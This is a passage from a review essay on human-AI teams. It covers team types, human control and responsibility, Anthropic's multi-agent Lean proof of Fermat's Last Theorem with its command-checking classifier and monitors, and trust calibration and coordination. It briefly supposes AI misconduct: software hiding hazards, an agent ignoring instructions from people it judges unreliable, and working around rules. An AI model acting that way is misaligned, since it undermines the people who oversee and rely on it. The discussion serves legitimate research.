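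- Leadership could belong to one member, rotate, be shared, or come from a manager outside the team.
- Communication could pass through a central member, run up and down a chain of command, or flow freely between everyone.

Hughes and Habli grouped studies together only if all four main labels matched. They left out two other characteristics, where the members are and how long the team lasts, because these were hard to apply to software. Five combinations of labels appeared at least three times and account for 42 of the 54 studies.

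| Type | Studies | Members | Work and leadership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 (34%) | One person, one AI | Take turns; different roles; one leader | AI suggests what a photograph shows, and a person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 (20%) | Three or more | Work as a unit; different roles; shared lead | Pilot, photographer and AI navigator photograph targets |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 (11%) | One person, one AI | Go back and forth; different roles; one leader | Person and AI cook in the video game *Overcooked*, each able to do only some steps |
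| Paired equanimity | 4 (7%) | One person, one AI | Go back and forth; same role; shared lead | Person and AI pass the ball in *Rocket League*, a football game played with cars |
| Group equanimity | 3 (6%) | Three or more | Work as a unit; same role; shared lead | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

The assistant type accounts for 34% of the 53 papers, or 33% of the 54 studies. In principle, either member of an assistant team could do the whole job alone, and researchers combine them in the hope of a better result. The *Overcooked* players have to work together because neither can reach every part of the cooking process, which is why Hughes and Habli call this dependency "forced".

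In these experiments, AI teammates are mostly advisers, and people hold most of the authority. People manage others in 20 studies and advise others in 4, while AI systems manage in 2 and advise in 32. The classification defines managing as directing or overseeing someone's work with authority, and advising as giving expert help without it.

The figure of 20 depends on fine distinctions, however. In one study, people estimated the price of a house, saw the AI system's estimate and adjusted it to produce the final answer. Hughes coded these people as managing the AI because they altered its output. In another study, people identified the object in a photograph after seeing the AI system's suggestion. Hughes did not code these people as managers, because they formed their own judgment. Both groups gave the final answer, so the figure would be higher if that counted as managing. It would probably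 be lower if managing required assigning work.

The teams were also small. In 34 of the papers, one person worked with one AI system. Other studies added people or AI systems, but none had several of both. The largest groups of AI teammates were in studies that used the space combat game *Netrek*, where one person fought alongside five to seven AI players.

### Why findings may not carry over

Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one form of interdependence apply to another, and the same doubt extends to the five types. The AI assistant and the *Rocket League* partner each work in a pair, but they have almost nothing else in common. The *Rocket League* players have the same abilities, and either can take the lead. An experiment on how they share the lead would be of little use to someone who sorts photographs with an AI assistant, because that person always makes the final decision.

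A single field can include studies of several types of human-AI team, and each type appears in more than one field. A literature review that averages every "human-AI team" in aviation could therefore mix teams whose software has quite different authority. This problem is separate from the familiar one of applying laboratory results in hospitals or cockpits. Hughes and Habli provide a checklist of questions about roles, leadership and communication so that researchers can at least report which kind of team they studied.

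The warning seems right, although Hughes and Habli don't test it, because their review compares how the teams were organised, not what the experiments found. Some results may well carry over. For instance, people who have just seen software make a serious error could become warier of it whether it was advising them or playing beside them.

The types also differ in fewer ways than four labels suggest. Across all five, those with a single leader have a chain of command and those with shared leadership have free communication, so one label largely predicts the other. Reciprocal interdependence is one-to-one by definition, so larger teams cannot receive that label. A reader could work out most of the classification by asking how many members a team has, whether they could swap jobs, and whether one of them has the final say.

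### Why a person is in charge

The National Academies report says researchers generally accept that a person should lead a human-AI team. The ethical reason is that people are legally and morally responsible for what they do. The practical reason is that they perform better when they are actively engaged in the work. A pilot who only watches the navigator will probably take over more slowly than one who has been making decisions all along.

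People can be in charge of an AI system without approving its every action. US defence policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Congressional Research Service analysis quoted in the National Academies report, this means that people must be broadly involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it in real time.

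A working group of the NATO alliance tried to specify what control does require. Its 2019 account, by Boardman and Butcher, describes meaningful human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence AI systems and enable the best possible operational outcomes. It gives five conditions. Suppose the drone crew's navigator proposes a route over a town:

1. The pilot must be free to choose, which includes refusing the route.
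2. The pilot must be able to affect the system's behaviour, so that a refusal actually changes where the aircraft goes.
3. The pilot needs time to engage with the software and alter its behaviour before the aircraft turns.
4. The pilot must understand the situation well enough, including the fact that there is a town below.
5. The pilot must be able to predict what the software will do next and how conditions such as wind will affect the result.

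Each condition can fail while the others hold. A pilot with a working override button has no meaningful control if the warning comes two seconds before the turn. A pilot who has plenty of time but faces discipline for every refusal also lacks meaningful control, because the choice isn't really free. Both cases would satisfy a written rule that "a human approves every route." The list is therefore more demanding than level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which requires only the person's approval.

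Lou and colleagues point out that AI members can weaken a hierarchy by redistributing expertise, even if nobody changes the rules. If the navigator knows more about the terrain than the pilot, the pilot still has the formal right to refuse a route but may have few grounds for doing so.

### Who answers for a mistake

Lou and colleagues note that an AI member cannot take full responsibility for its errors, so the team has to assign that responsibility to people. The National Academies committee treats this as part of dividing the work. Whoever decides which tasks go to the machine should also decide who is responsible if it performs them badly.

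Assigning responsibility after harm has occurred is harder, and Hughes and Habli mention two well-known difficulties. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a learning system does something nobody could have predicted or controlled, so blaming any one person seems unfair. The *problem of many hands* arises when many people contributed to the harm but none contributed enough to answer for all of it. If an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, those people might include the clinician who accepted it, the hospital that bought the system, the firm that trained it and the regulator that approved it. Hughes and Habli add that regulators usually assess the clinician and the device separately, although the mistake may come from how the two work together.

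The five conditions for control suggest one way to assign responsibility, though the National Academies report does not use them for this. A clinician who had time to check the dose, understood the patient's condition and could easily have changed the prescription should answer for accepting it. If the hospital allowed ten seconds per prescription, much of the responsibility should move to whoever set that limit. A simpler rule that always blames the person who clicked "approve" would let an organisation keep someone in the process mainly to take the blame.

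Even a sensible rule of this kind becomes difficult to apply when one person has to answer for dozens of AI members.

### One person, many agents

The AI company Anthropic has published accounts of two projects with far larger teams than those in Hughes and Habli's review. In both, AI agents had to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

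The first project took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, "working largely autonomously". The company's later account of the project, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), also mentions direction from the researcher. The two descriptions are compatible because a person can set a project's direction without seeing its individual steps, as directors of large laboratories often do.

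Anthropic then repeated the task with 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, and no researcher steering them. They finished in 28.7 hours and wrote a proof one-seventh as long as the first. Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, an article on the French news site Numerama, calls the lead a manager and the helpers assistants, and says that Anthropic let the agents organise themselves.

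People had nevertheless made several important decisions before the agents began. Martin reports that Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the earlier project. Anthropic also created the hierarchy, telling the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents organised the rest of the work themselves.

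Software did much of what a human supervisor might have done during the run. It reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained, and each time encouraged it to keep going. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions, and a grader checked the finished proofs. The agents had no internet access.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no level for agents that need a second machine to approve every command. These agents acted without asking a person, which puts them near the top of the scale, but their need for approval puts them in the middle.

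A person could not have taken over the classifier's job. Someone who watched 1,000 agents equally for all 28.7 hours without sleep would have had about 103 seconds for each. That is too little to meet the NATO group's third condition, time to engage with the system, and almost certainly too little to meet the fourth, understanding the situation. People could still choose the goal, the tools and the limits, so most human control came before the work began and in the design of the checks.

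This worked partly because mathematics suits it unusually well. The people at Anthropic could state exactly what they wanted and use Lean to check whether they had it. An agent that drafts a company's hiring policy has no equivalent checker, so someone must read the draft and think about it. A manager with dozens of these agents would soon have more drafts than they could read.

### Teammates or staff?

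Anthropic uses "team" both for people working with agents and for agents working with each other, but its descriptions often suggest a manager and staff. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people and agents work towards shared goals, "with teams of humans setting the strategy, and Claude executing the work". *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a second use of "teammate", in which a lead agent in Anthropic's programming tool can delegate work to several other agents. Here the word refers to the agents' relationship to one another, not to the user.

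Hierarchy seems to help the agents as well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results. They have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers, each with its own goals and no clear hierarchy. The 1,000-agent run avoided this problem by giving every helper the same boss.

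The first Fermat project fits the definition of a human-AI team as people and AI systems working interdependently, with the researcher as its leader. The second probably doesn't, because no person worked alongside the agents. It was a team of AI systems managed by people outside it. None of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli reviewed had an outside manager. None had pooled interdependence either, in which members contribute separately, though the second project's helpers came fairly close to it when they proved different statements. An AI member managed anyone in only two of the studies, while one agent in the second project managed 999 others. Laboratory research on human-AI teams therefore offers little direct evidence about projects like the second.

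"Manager and staff" describes the flow of work in both projects better than "teammates" does, since someone assigns tasks, others carry them out, and the results go back up for checking. It describes responsibility less well, because a careless employee can be disciplined and may deserve part of the blame, while an agent can bear none of it. A person who directs more agents has more to answer for and less time to check each one. Calling the agents "staff" could also lead that person to take less responsibility. In the experiment on AI "employees" by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose organisations already had such employees took less responsibility for work they thought an AI employee had done.

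Microsoft has proposed giving its models less discretion than most employees have. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

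The last requirement conflicts with some of what researchers value in a teammate. A good human colleague who finds the usual procedure blocked will often find another way and explain later. Lou and colleagues recommend fluid roles of this kind, but under Microsoft's draft, a model that got round a rule in this way would be misbehaving, even if the result pleased everyone. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* had already rejected the idea of an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company will sacrifice maximum capability to put human control first.

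The draft describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but it isn't evidence that they will. THE Journal reports that Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and Revell (2026) says in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it is meant to guide development from 2027. The rule about failing a task would be particularly useful to someone directing dozens of agents, who cannot watch each agent decide whether a rule matters but can read a list of the tasks that agents stopped and reported as blocked.

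## When do people trust AI teammates, and when should they?

A person who directs dozens of agents can't check everything they produce, and a busy pilot can't check every waypoint, so both have to take some of the work on trust. Most researchers use the definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, which the National Academies report quotes. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A pilot would not need to trust the navigation software if they could already see every hazard on a route, because nothing would be uncertain, or if they lost nothing by flying a bad route, because they would not be vulnerable.

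Reliance is what the pilot does with the route, such as flying it, checking it first or plotting another. Trust is only one influence on reliance. Lee and See's framework also includes self-confidence and workload, so a pilot who distrusts the software may still fly its route because a storm leaves no time to plot a better one. Trustworthiness is a property of the software and concerns how well it does its job. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a person's perception of another party's trustworthiness.

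Trust is calibrated when a person's perception of the system's trustworthiness is accurate. A pilot who overtrusts navigation software will use it where it performs badly (misuse), while one who undertrusts it will ignore it where it performs well (disuse). *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a condition from the literature on automation, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A pilot who trusts the software for its pleasant voice might happen to trust it exactly as much as it deserves, but that trust would stay the same if an update made the routes worse.

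### A worked example

Suppose the drone crew's software navigator proposes 100 routes. Ninety cross flat country, where the software is right 95% of the time, and ten cross mountains, where it is right 60% of the time. The pilot, plotting alone, would be right 80% of the time over both kinds of terrain. The table gives the expected number of correct routes for four ways of using the software.

| What the pilot does | Right over flat country (of 90) | Right over mountains (of 10) | Total right |
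|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 85.5 | 6 | 91.5 |
| Never follows it | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Follows it only over flat country | 85.5 | 8 | 93.5 |
| Follows it on 90 routes picked at random | 84.15 | 6.2 | 90.35 |

The last two pilots rely on the software equally often, but one gets about three more routes right. The pilot who picks at random would do better to follow the software every time. Selective reliance therefore helps only if the pilot can tell mountain routes from flat ones well enough. Deciding a mountain route without the software gains 0.2 of a correct route on average, while doing the same for a flat route loses 0.15. A pilot who recognises all ten mountain routes but also mistakes 14 flat routes for mountain ones gets 91.4 routes right on average, slightly fewer than a pilot who always follows the software.

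This is a problem for a common way of measuring trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI system's predictions. That count is 90 for both of the last two pilots. Questionnaires have a similar weakness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that researchers often measure trust as a general attitude, although assessing calibration requires comparing people's judgments with the system's performance on particular cases.

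Undertrust is much worse than overtrust in this example. Never following the software loses 13.5 correct routes compared with the best policy, while always following it loses only 2. But those two routes could matter more than all the others if a wrong route over flat country wastes fuel and a wrong route over mountains destroys the aircraft. It also matters what else the pilot could be doing. The National Academies report cites Erin Chiou and Lee's argument that it can be sensible to rely on a system that does a task worse than a person would, if doing so frees the person for something more important.

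The pilot also has to be more accurate than the software over mountains. If both were right 60% of the time there, recognising the mountain routes would not help. The National Academies committee cites research with a similar finding, that calibration makes no difference when people and machines tend to do well and badly on the same cases.

### How trust forms, breaks and is repaired

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, and learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. A pilot on a first mission with the navigator has little learned trust of their own, so the navigator's reputation matters more.

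In a well-known 1995 model of trust between people, Roger Mayer and colleagues proposed that we judge others on ability, integrity and benevolence. For the navigator, ability means plotting good routes. Integrity might mean sticking to principles the pilot accepts, such as never hiding a hazard to make a route look better. Benevolence, the wish to do the pilot good, is hard to attribute to software because, as Groom and Nass argued, a machine has no needs or interests of its own. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's alternative, which Tielman and colleagues describe, separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust, but it still includes benevolence as part of moral trust.

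People respond to an AI teammate's moral conduct, whatever they think causes it. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes an experiment with teams of two people and one AI, played by a member of the research staff. The AI did something ethical or unethical in each of three missions. Its unethical actions significantly affected nearly all the measures of trust, which included how closely people monitored their teammates and how much they feared them. A reliable system could therefore lose its teammates' trust by using methods they find unacceptable.

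Poor performance and distrust also tend to go together. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied drone crews with a simulated AI member. Crews that performed badly trusted it less than other crews did, and trust in it declined over time. Low trust may have led these crews to coordinate badly, or they may have trusted the AI less because they blamed it for poor results.

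Average trust ratings can also mislead. According to the National Academies report, when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, one high and one low, and their general readiness to trust does not explain the split well. If half the pilots rate their trust at 5 out of 5 after a failure and the other half at 1, the average of 3 describes none of them. The committee also wants researchers to measure distrust separately from trust. A pilot who has never used the navigator has no trust in it yet, whereas one who believes it conceals hazards distrusts it, and a run of good routes may not be enough to change that belief.

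Designers use trust repair to win back trust after a failure, for example with an apology or an explanation, and trust dampening to lower trust that is too high. Tielman and colleagues report that researchers have worked much more on raising trust than on lowering it. That imbalance is strange if the aim is calibration, because overtrust can persist even after people see a system fail. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, 26 people met a guide robot, and then smoke and a fire alarm simulated an emergency. All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

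Repairing trust can do harm. Suppose the navigator sends the aircraft into a valley with no way out, then apologises so well that the pilot trusts it as much as before. The pilot will keep following it over mountains, where it is still wrong 40% of the time. It would be more useful to tell the pilot that the software often fails over mountains but is reliable elsewhere. Unlike a general apology, this would reduce trust on mountain routes while preserving it on others.

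### What explanations and confidence displays do

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, sorts the remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence themselves. Cognitive forcing, for example, might require the pilot to sketch a route before seeing the software's. The others help people understand the system and its reliability by explaining its output or showing how certain that output is.

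Explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four kinds of AI advice, which either combined several types of data in one recommendation or gave them separately, with or without an explanation in ordinary language. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate when people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and by 3.8 points for separated advice.

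But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. This difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction. So the overall gain must have come mainly from people following correct advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

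In the drone example, this resembles moving a sceptical pilot closer to always following the software. Because the software is usually right, this could take the pilot from 80 correct routes towards 91.5, but not to 93.5, which requires treating the mountain routes differently. An experiment with mostly correct advice can therefore make explanations look good even if they only make people more compliant.

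A confidence display more directly helps people tell when to rely on the software. If the navigation software showed 95% confidence for flat routes and 60% for mountain ones, the pilot would know which to take over. The display helps only if its figures are accurate, and software that gets a mountain route wrong may also give the wrong confidence figure for it. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores in 2020 and found that they helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the joint decisions. They suggested that people may also need knowledge that makes up for the system's errors, as a pilot who knows the software is guessing would still need to know a better route.

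Reviewers of this research do not always separate increasing trust from calibrating it. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance*, a review of 37 papers, treats transparency, explanation and ethical design as ways to build trust, and the "black box" nature of AI teammates as an obstacle to it. But transparency about a bad system should reduce trust in it. A designer who judges transparency by how much trust it produces will be tempted to leave out the system's weaknesses.

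The National Academies committee thinks researchers should study transparency together with the directability that Christoffersen and Woods called for. A pilot gains little from seeing that the next route crosses a mountain if they can't change the route. The committee also notes that explanations are not always necessary or possible. Dog handlers, for instance, learn when to trust a dog by watching how it behaves.

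### When trust belongs to a team

Psychologists define team trust as the members' shared belief that they can rely on one another to do their jobs and act honestly and cooperatively. It can differ from trust in any one member. For example, a pilot may think the navigator is mediocre but trust the crew because the photographer always notices when a route will miss the target. Tielman and colleagues observe that studies of human-AI teams often measure individual members' beliefs instead.

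Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, measured both in two experiments. In the first, 247 pairs, each with a designer and a software developer, exchanged text messages to design a fitness app for one group of users and then for another. Each partner had information the other needed. The researchers told some designers that the developer was an AI system and others that the developer was a person. In fact, every developer was a person who had practised writing as people expect a chatbot to write, sticking to facts and avoiding emotion. All the developers had the same training, so any difference in trust probably came from what the designers believed about them.

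Designers trusted the supposed AI system slightly less than developers described as human, by an estimated 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.47). About half of this difference arose because they saw the AI partner as less trustworthy. By the standard of calibration, these designers were probably undertrusting their partners, who had the same information and training as the developers described as human.

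The second experiment used 106 teams of three, adding a marketing expert to each. Trust in the developer, trust in the team and performance did not differ significantly between teams with a supposed AI member and all-human teams. In both kinds of team, members who trusted one another more also trusted the team more. Georganta and Ulfert conclude that team trust develops similarly in both.

The designers and marketing experts rated their emotional trust in the developer at 3.21 if they believed it was an AI system and 3.44 if they believed it was a person. That gap of 0.23 is almost as large as the one in the first experiment, but with only 106 teams it was not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't show that adding a third member removes the difference. The evidence of equal trust is better for the developer's competence and reliability, where the ratings were 3.93 for a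 believed AI system and 3.95 for a believed person.

These experiments are also older than their publication date suggests, since the journal first received the paper in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Participants who use language models every day might expect something quite different from an AI developer. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* describes a later experiment in which small groups brainstormed before a third member, either a person or an AI system, joined them. Groups joined by an AI system felt less cohesive and identified less with the team. Georganta and Ulfert had found practically no difference in how strongly their three-member teams identified with the team. One possible reason is that their teams started together, whereas the brainstorming groups already felt somewhat like a group before the AI system arrived.

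A third team member can also change what people think of the AI system itself. In *You, Me, and the AI* (2025), Türkü Erengin, Roman Briker and Simon de Jong report an online experiment and a study in which people with a financial incentive worked with an AI system that had a physical body. In both, people trusted the AI teammate more if a human teammate trusted it, but this link disappeared if they considered the human teammate less trustworthy. The second study was observational, and teammates may have agreed partly because they had watched the same machine, so the experiment is better evidence that one person's opinion influences another's.

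Following a colleague's lead is sensible if the colleague has more experience with the system, but that experience may not cover the new user's task. Suppose an experienced pilot who has only flown over flat country tells a new pilot that the navigation software is nearly always right. That trust is justified over flat country, but it will make the new pilot overconfident over mountains. Colleagues need to say where the software has worked as well as how much they trust it.

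AI teammates also need a way to decide whom to rely on. Tielman and colleagues call this artificial trust, meaning an agent's internal estimate of how far it can rely on someone. In their example, an agent that can ask either of two people for help chooses the one who is nearby and idle over the one who is busy and far away. Hardly anyone would object to that, but many people would object if an agent recorded them as unreliable and began ignoring their instructions. Some researchers also deny that a machine can trust at all. Tielman and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the agent to trust people too much and for people to trust the agent too little, especially where moral questions arise.

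### Trust in the product and trust in its maker

A pilot who says "I trust the navigator" may mean the program, the company that wrote it or the commander who installed it. Tielman and colleagues compare an AI system to an employee who represents a company, and ask whether trust in the system can be separated from trust in the people behind it. They say researchers have not studied the influence of the developer's reputation enough, and ask whether people's trust in a manager affects their trust in an AI teammate the manager introduces.

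A person can have one kind of trust without the other. A pilot may rely on the navigator's routes after hundreds of good ones and still suspect that its maker sells the flight data. These attitudes are consistent because trust concerns a particular matter, and planning routes is a different matter from protecting data. Experience with the product is good evidence about its ability but much weaker evidence about benevolence, which for software is probably best understood as a question about the people who build it and decide how it behaves.

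Over time, even trust in the product's ability depends on the company that makes it. A human navigator's ability rarely changes overnight, but a company can replace the model behind its software without changing the name or the screen. The pilot's hundreds of good routes are then evidence about the old version. To trust the new version without testing it, the pilot has to trust that the company tested it properly and will announce any change that matters. If the company's interests conflict with the pilot's, the pilot has another reason to be cautious.

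### Trust over months

Most of this evidence comes from brief encounters. The sessions in Georganta and Ulfert's first experiment lasted about an hour. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) says that most studies of AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session and measure trust immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether any effect lasts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* and found that very few dealt with how teams improve over the long term. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) says that most research on trust in language models uses set tasks or controlled settings, which leaves everyday use poorly understood.

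A short session also gives people little chance to learn where a system fails. If a pilot sees 20 of the navigator's routes in an hour, in the same proportions as before, only two will cross mountains. For about 36% of pilots, the software will get both right, so they will finish the session without seeing it make a mistake over mountains. A researcher might conclude that these pilots were bad at calibrating their trust, when they had no opportunity to do it.

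The few longer studies suggest that more experience does not always correct poorly calibrated trust. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance* describes a field study by Patricia Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust may have been well calibrated, since an imperfect system can deserve a lot of trust. But *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people about their AI use in three waves, suggests that their trust may have drifted towards overreliance on AI for complex technical tasks, beyond what they could verify.

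Months of use can also change the person. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance* raises the question of what happens to professionals' own judgement if they use a highly capable system without improving it. In the drone example, recognising mountain routes helps the pilot only because the pilot is right 80% of the time on them. If that falls to 60% after a year of rarely plotting routes, the pilot may know exactly when the software is unreliable but be unable to do any better.

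## How do people and AI systems coordinate their actions?

Coordination means fitting each team member's actions to the others', in timing as well as content. A pilot who trusts the navigation software exactly as much as it deserves can still miss a target because a waypoint arrived ten seconds late. One account of coordination grew out of research on human conversation. Another came from machine learning, where programs that played very well with copies of themselves were poor partners for people.

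### Joint activity

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Herbert Clark's analysis of what two people must do to hold a conversation. An activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are working in parallel rather than jointly. The same is true of someone who has an AI agent write half a report overnight and pastes it in unread.

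People who work together enter into a *basic compact*, a usually tacit agreement to support the coordination and not to drop out without telling the others. Suppose Alice knows the way home from a party, and Bob will follow her car. If they have agreed on this, Alice will drive more slowly and avoid complicated short cuts. If Bob has only heard from a friend that Alice knows about the plan, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide she is lost, and give up. Alice may then circle back to look for him.

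Joint activity is a wider idea than a team because the compact doesn't require a common goal. Drivers on a motorway each want only to travel safely themselves, but they signal and follow the rules because each depends on the others doing so. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others that they can no longer use the usual rules to predict what the car will do.

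*Common ground* is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. It lets them say very little and still be understood. In one operation, a patient's heart slowed, and the junior anaesthetist's treatment made it beat too fast. The senior anaesthetist came back, glanced at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat. The junior replied that it was better than a slow one, and the senior understood from this that the heart had slowed earlier.

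Common ground comes from what people know beforehand, what has happened since they began, and what they can see now. It can fail without anyone noticing. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether a staff officer had seen it and telephoned to check.

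The parties must also be mutually predictable. In a relay race, the waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, which works only if both runners can predict each other's speed. Finally, the parties must be mutually directable, so that each can redirect the others when conditions change. For example, a photographer who asks the pilot for another pass over the target relies on the pilot to adjust.

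### What a machine team player has to do

Klein, Woods and colleagues turned these requirements into ten challenges for software agents. They thought no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the compact that people make with one another. They expected that future agents might, at best, join a team as a young child or a novice does, with a brittle and literal-minded grasp of language. Language-model agents now understand language much better than that, but several of the challenges require more than understanding language.

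Three of the challenges concern what the members are trying to do. An agent must keep the basic compact, so an AI navigator that loses its terrain data should alert the pilot rather than keep sending guesses. It must be able to negotiate goals, for instance when low fuel means the crew can photograph only one of two targets. It must also plan collaboratively, revising its plan as the others respond.

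The agents of 2026 do much of this. They can revise a plan halfway through a job, discuss priorities in ordinary language and report that they can't finish. They have been weaker at checking that they have understood the job. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in conversation logs that language models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out, partly because models made early assumptions and did not recover from them. In the joint-activity account, this is a failure to repair common ground.

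Both studies tested models that are now old, and training may be able to fix much of the problem. Shirley Wu and colleagues pointed out in *CollabLLM* (2025) that developers usually reward a model for its next reply, which does little to encourage questions that would help three messages later. Instead, they rewarded a model for its effect on the whole conversation. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

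Four more challenges concern what team members know about each other. An agent needs an adequate model of its teammates so that it can detect, for example, that the pilot is struggling. It must interpret their signals, such as a long pause before an answer. It must also reveal its own status and intentions. Airliners' flight-management computers often failed to do this, and pilots were left wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Finally, people and agents must be able to predict each other.

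A language-model agent can answer all three of the airline pilots' questions in a sentence, but a fluent answer may be wrong. It can recognise irritation in a typed message, but it can't notice a pause or a worried glance unless someone has given it access to them. An office agent may also miss unwritten norms. Predictability is probably the hardest of the four. People often predict what a colleague will do by imagining themselves in the colleague's place, and Klein, Woods and colleagues warned that this rarely works for machines. People may be tempted to try it anyway when an agent talks like a colleague.

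Adapting to people can make an agent even less predictable. If the navigator keeps adjusting the timing of its waypoints to suit the pilot's habits, the pilot can't learn when to expect them. Designers therefore can't assume that more adaptation is always better.

Making agents directable is a separate challenge. Klein, Woods and colleagues recommended *policies*, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change without rewriting its code. For example, a commander might forbid the aircraft to fly below 500 metres near a village until further notice. Agents can now work under such limits. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent mathematics project, a classifier checked every command before it took effect.

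The last two challenges are to help manage the team's attention and to limit the effort that coordination takes. Klein, Woods and colleagues give the example of ice forming on one wing of an aircraft. An autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit, when they suddenly have to take over. An alarm with a fixed threshold usually sounds either too early or too late. A good human co-pilot would mention the problem when it started to matter, but keep quiet if the captain was busy with something worse.

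AI agents still have the most to improve in how they coordinate with people. They can write updates much faster than anyone can read them, and an agent that sends a 600-word account of a one-line change shifts the work of coordination to its reader. For someone who directs dozens of agents, this extra work may matter more than any of the agents' mistakes.

### Designing from interdependence

The ten challenges describe a good machine teammate in general, but not what a particular team needs from one. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) proposed a way to find out in *Coactive Design*. They observed that engineers had usually tried to make machines more self-sufficient (able to do a job without help) or more self-directed (free to do it without permission). In coactive design, the engineer first works out how the team members' tasks depend on each other, then builds the machine's abilities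 to suit. Similarly, a pianist may play the same notes in a solo and a duet, but the duet also requires listening, keeping time with someone else and giving cues.

The 2010 version required an agent to be aware of interdependence, to take it into account and to be capable of supporting it. These requirements are hard to turn into software. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in a later paper also called *Coactive Design*, replaced them with three that engineers can build and test:

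- *Observability*: members can see the relevant parts of one another's status and of what each knows about the task.
- *Predictability*: members can foresee one another's actions well enough to plan around them.
- *Directability*: members can influence one another's actions, by an order, a suggestion or a timely warning.

Christoffersen and Woods had counted prediction as part of observability. The 2014 paper makes it a separate requirement and applies all three requirements in both directions, so the navigator should be able to observe and predict the pilot too.

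A dependency is *hard* if the work can't proceed without help, and *soft* if help would only make the work faster or more reliable. Telling a teammate "I'm running late" is a typical response to a soft dependency. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependencies.

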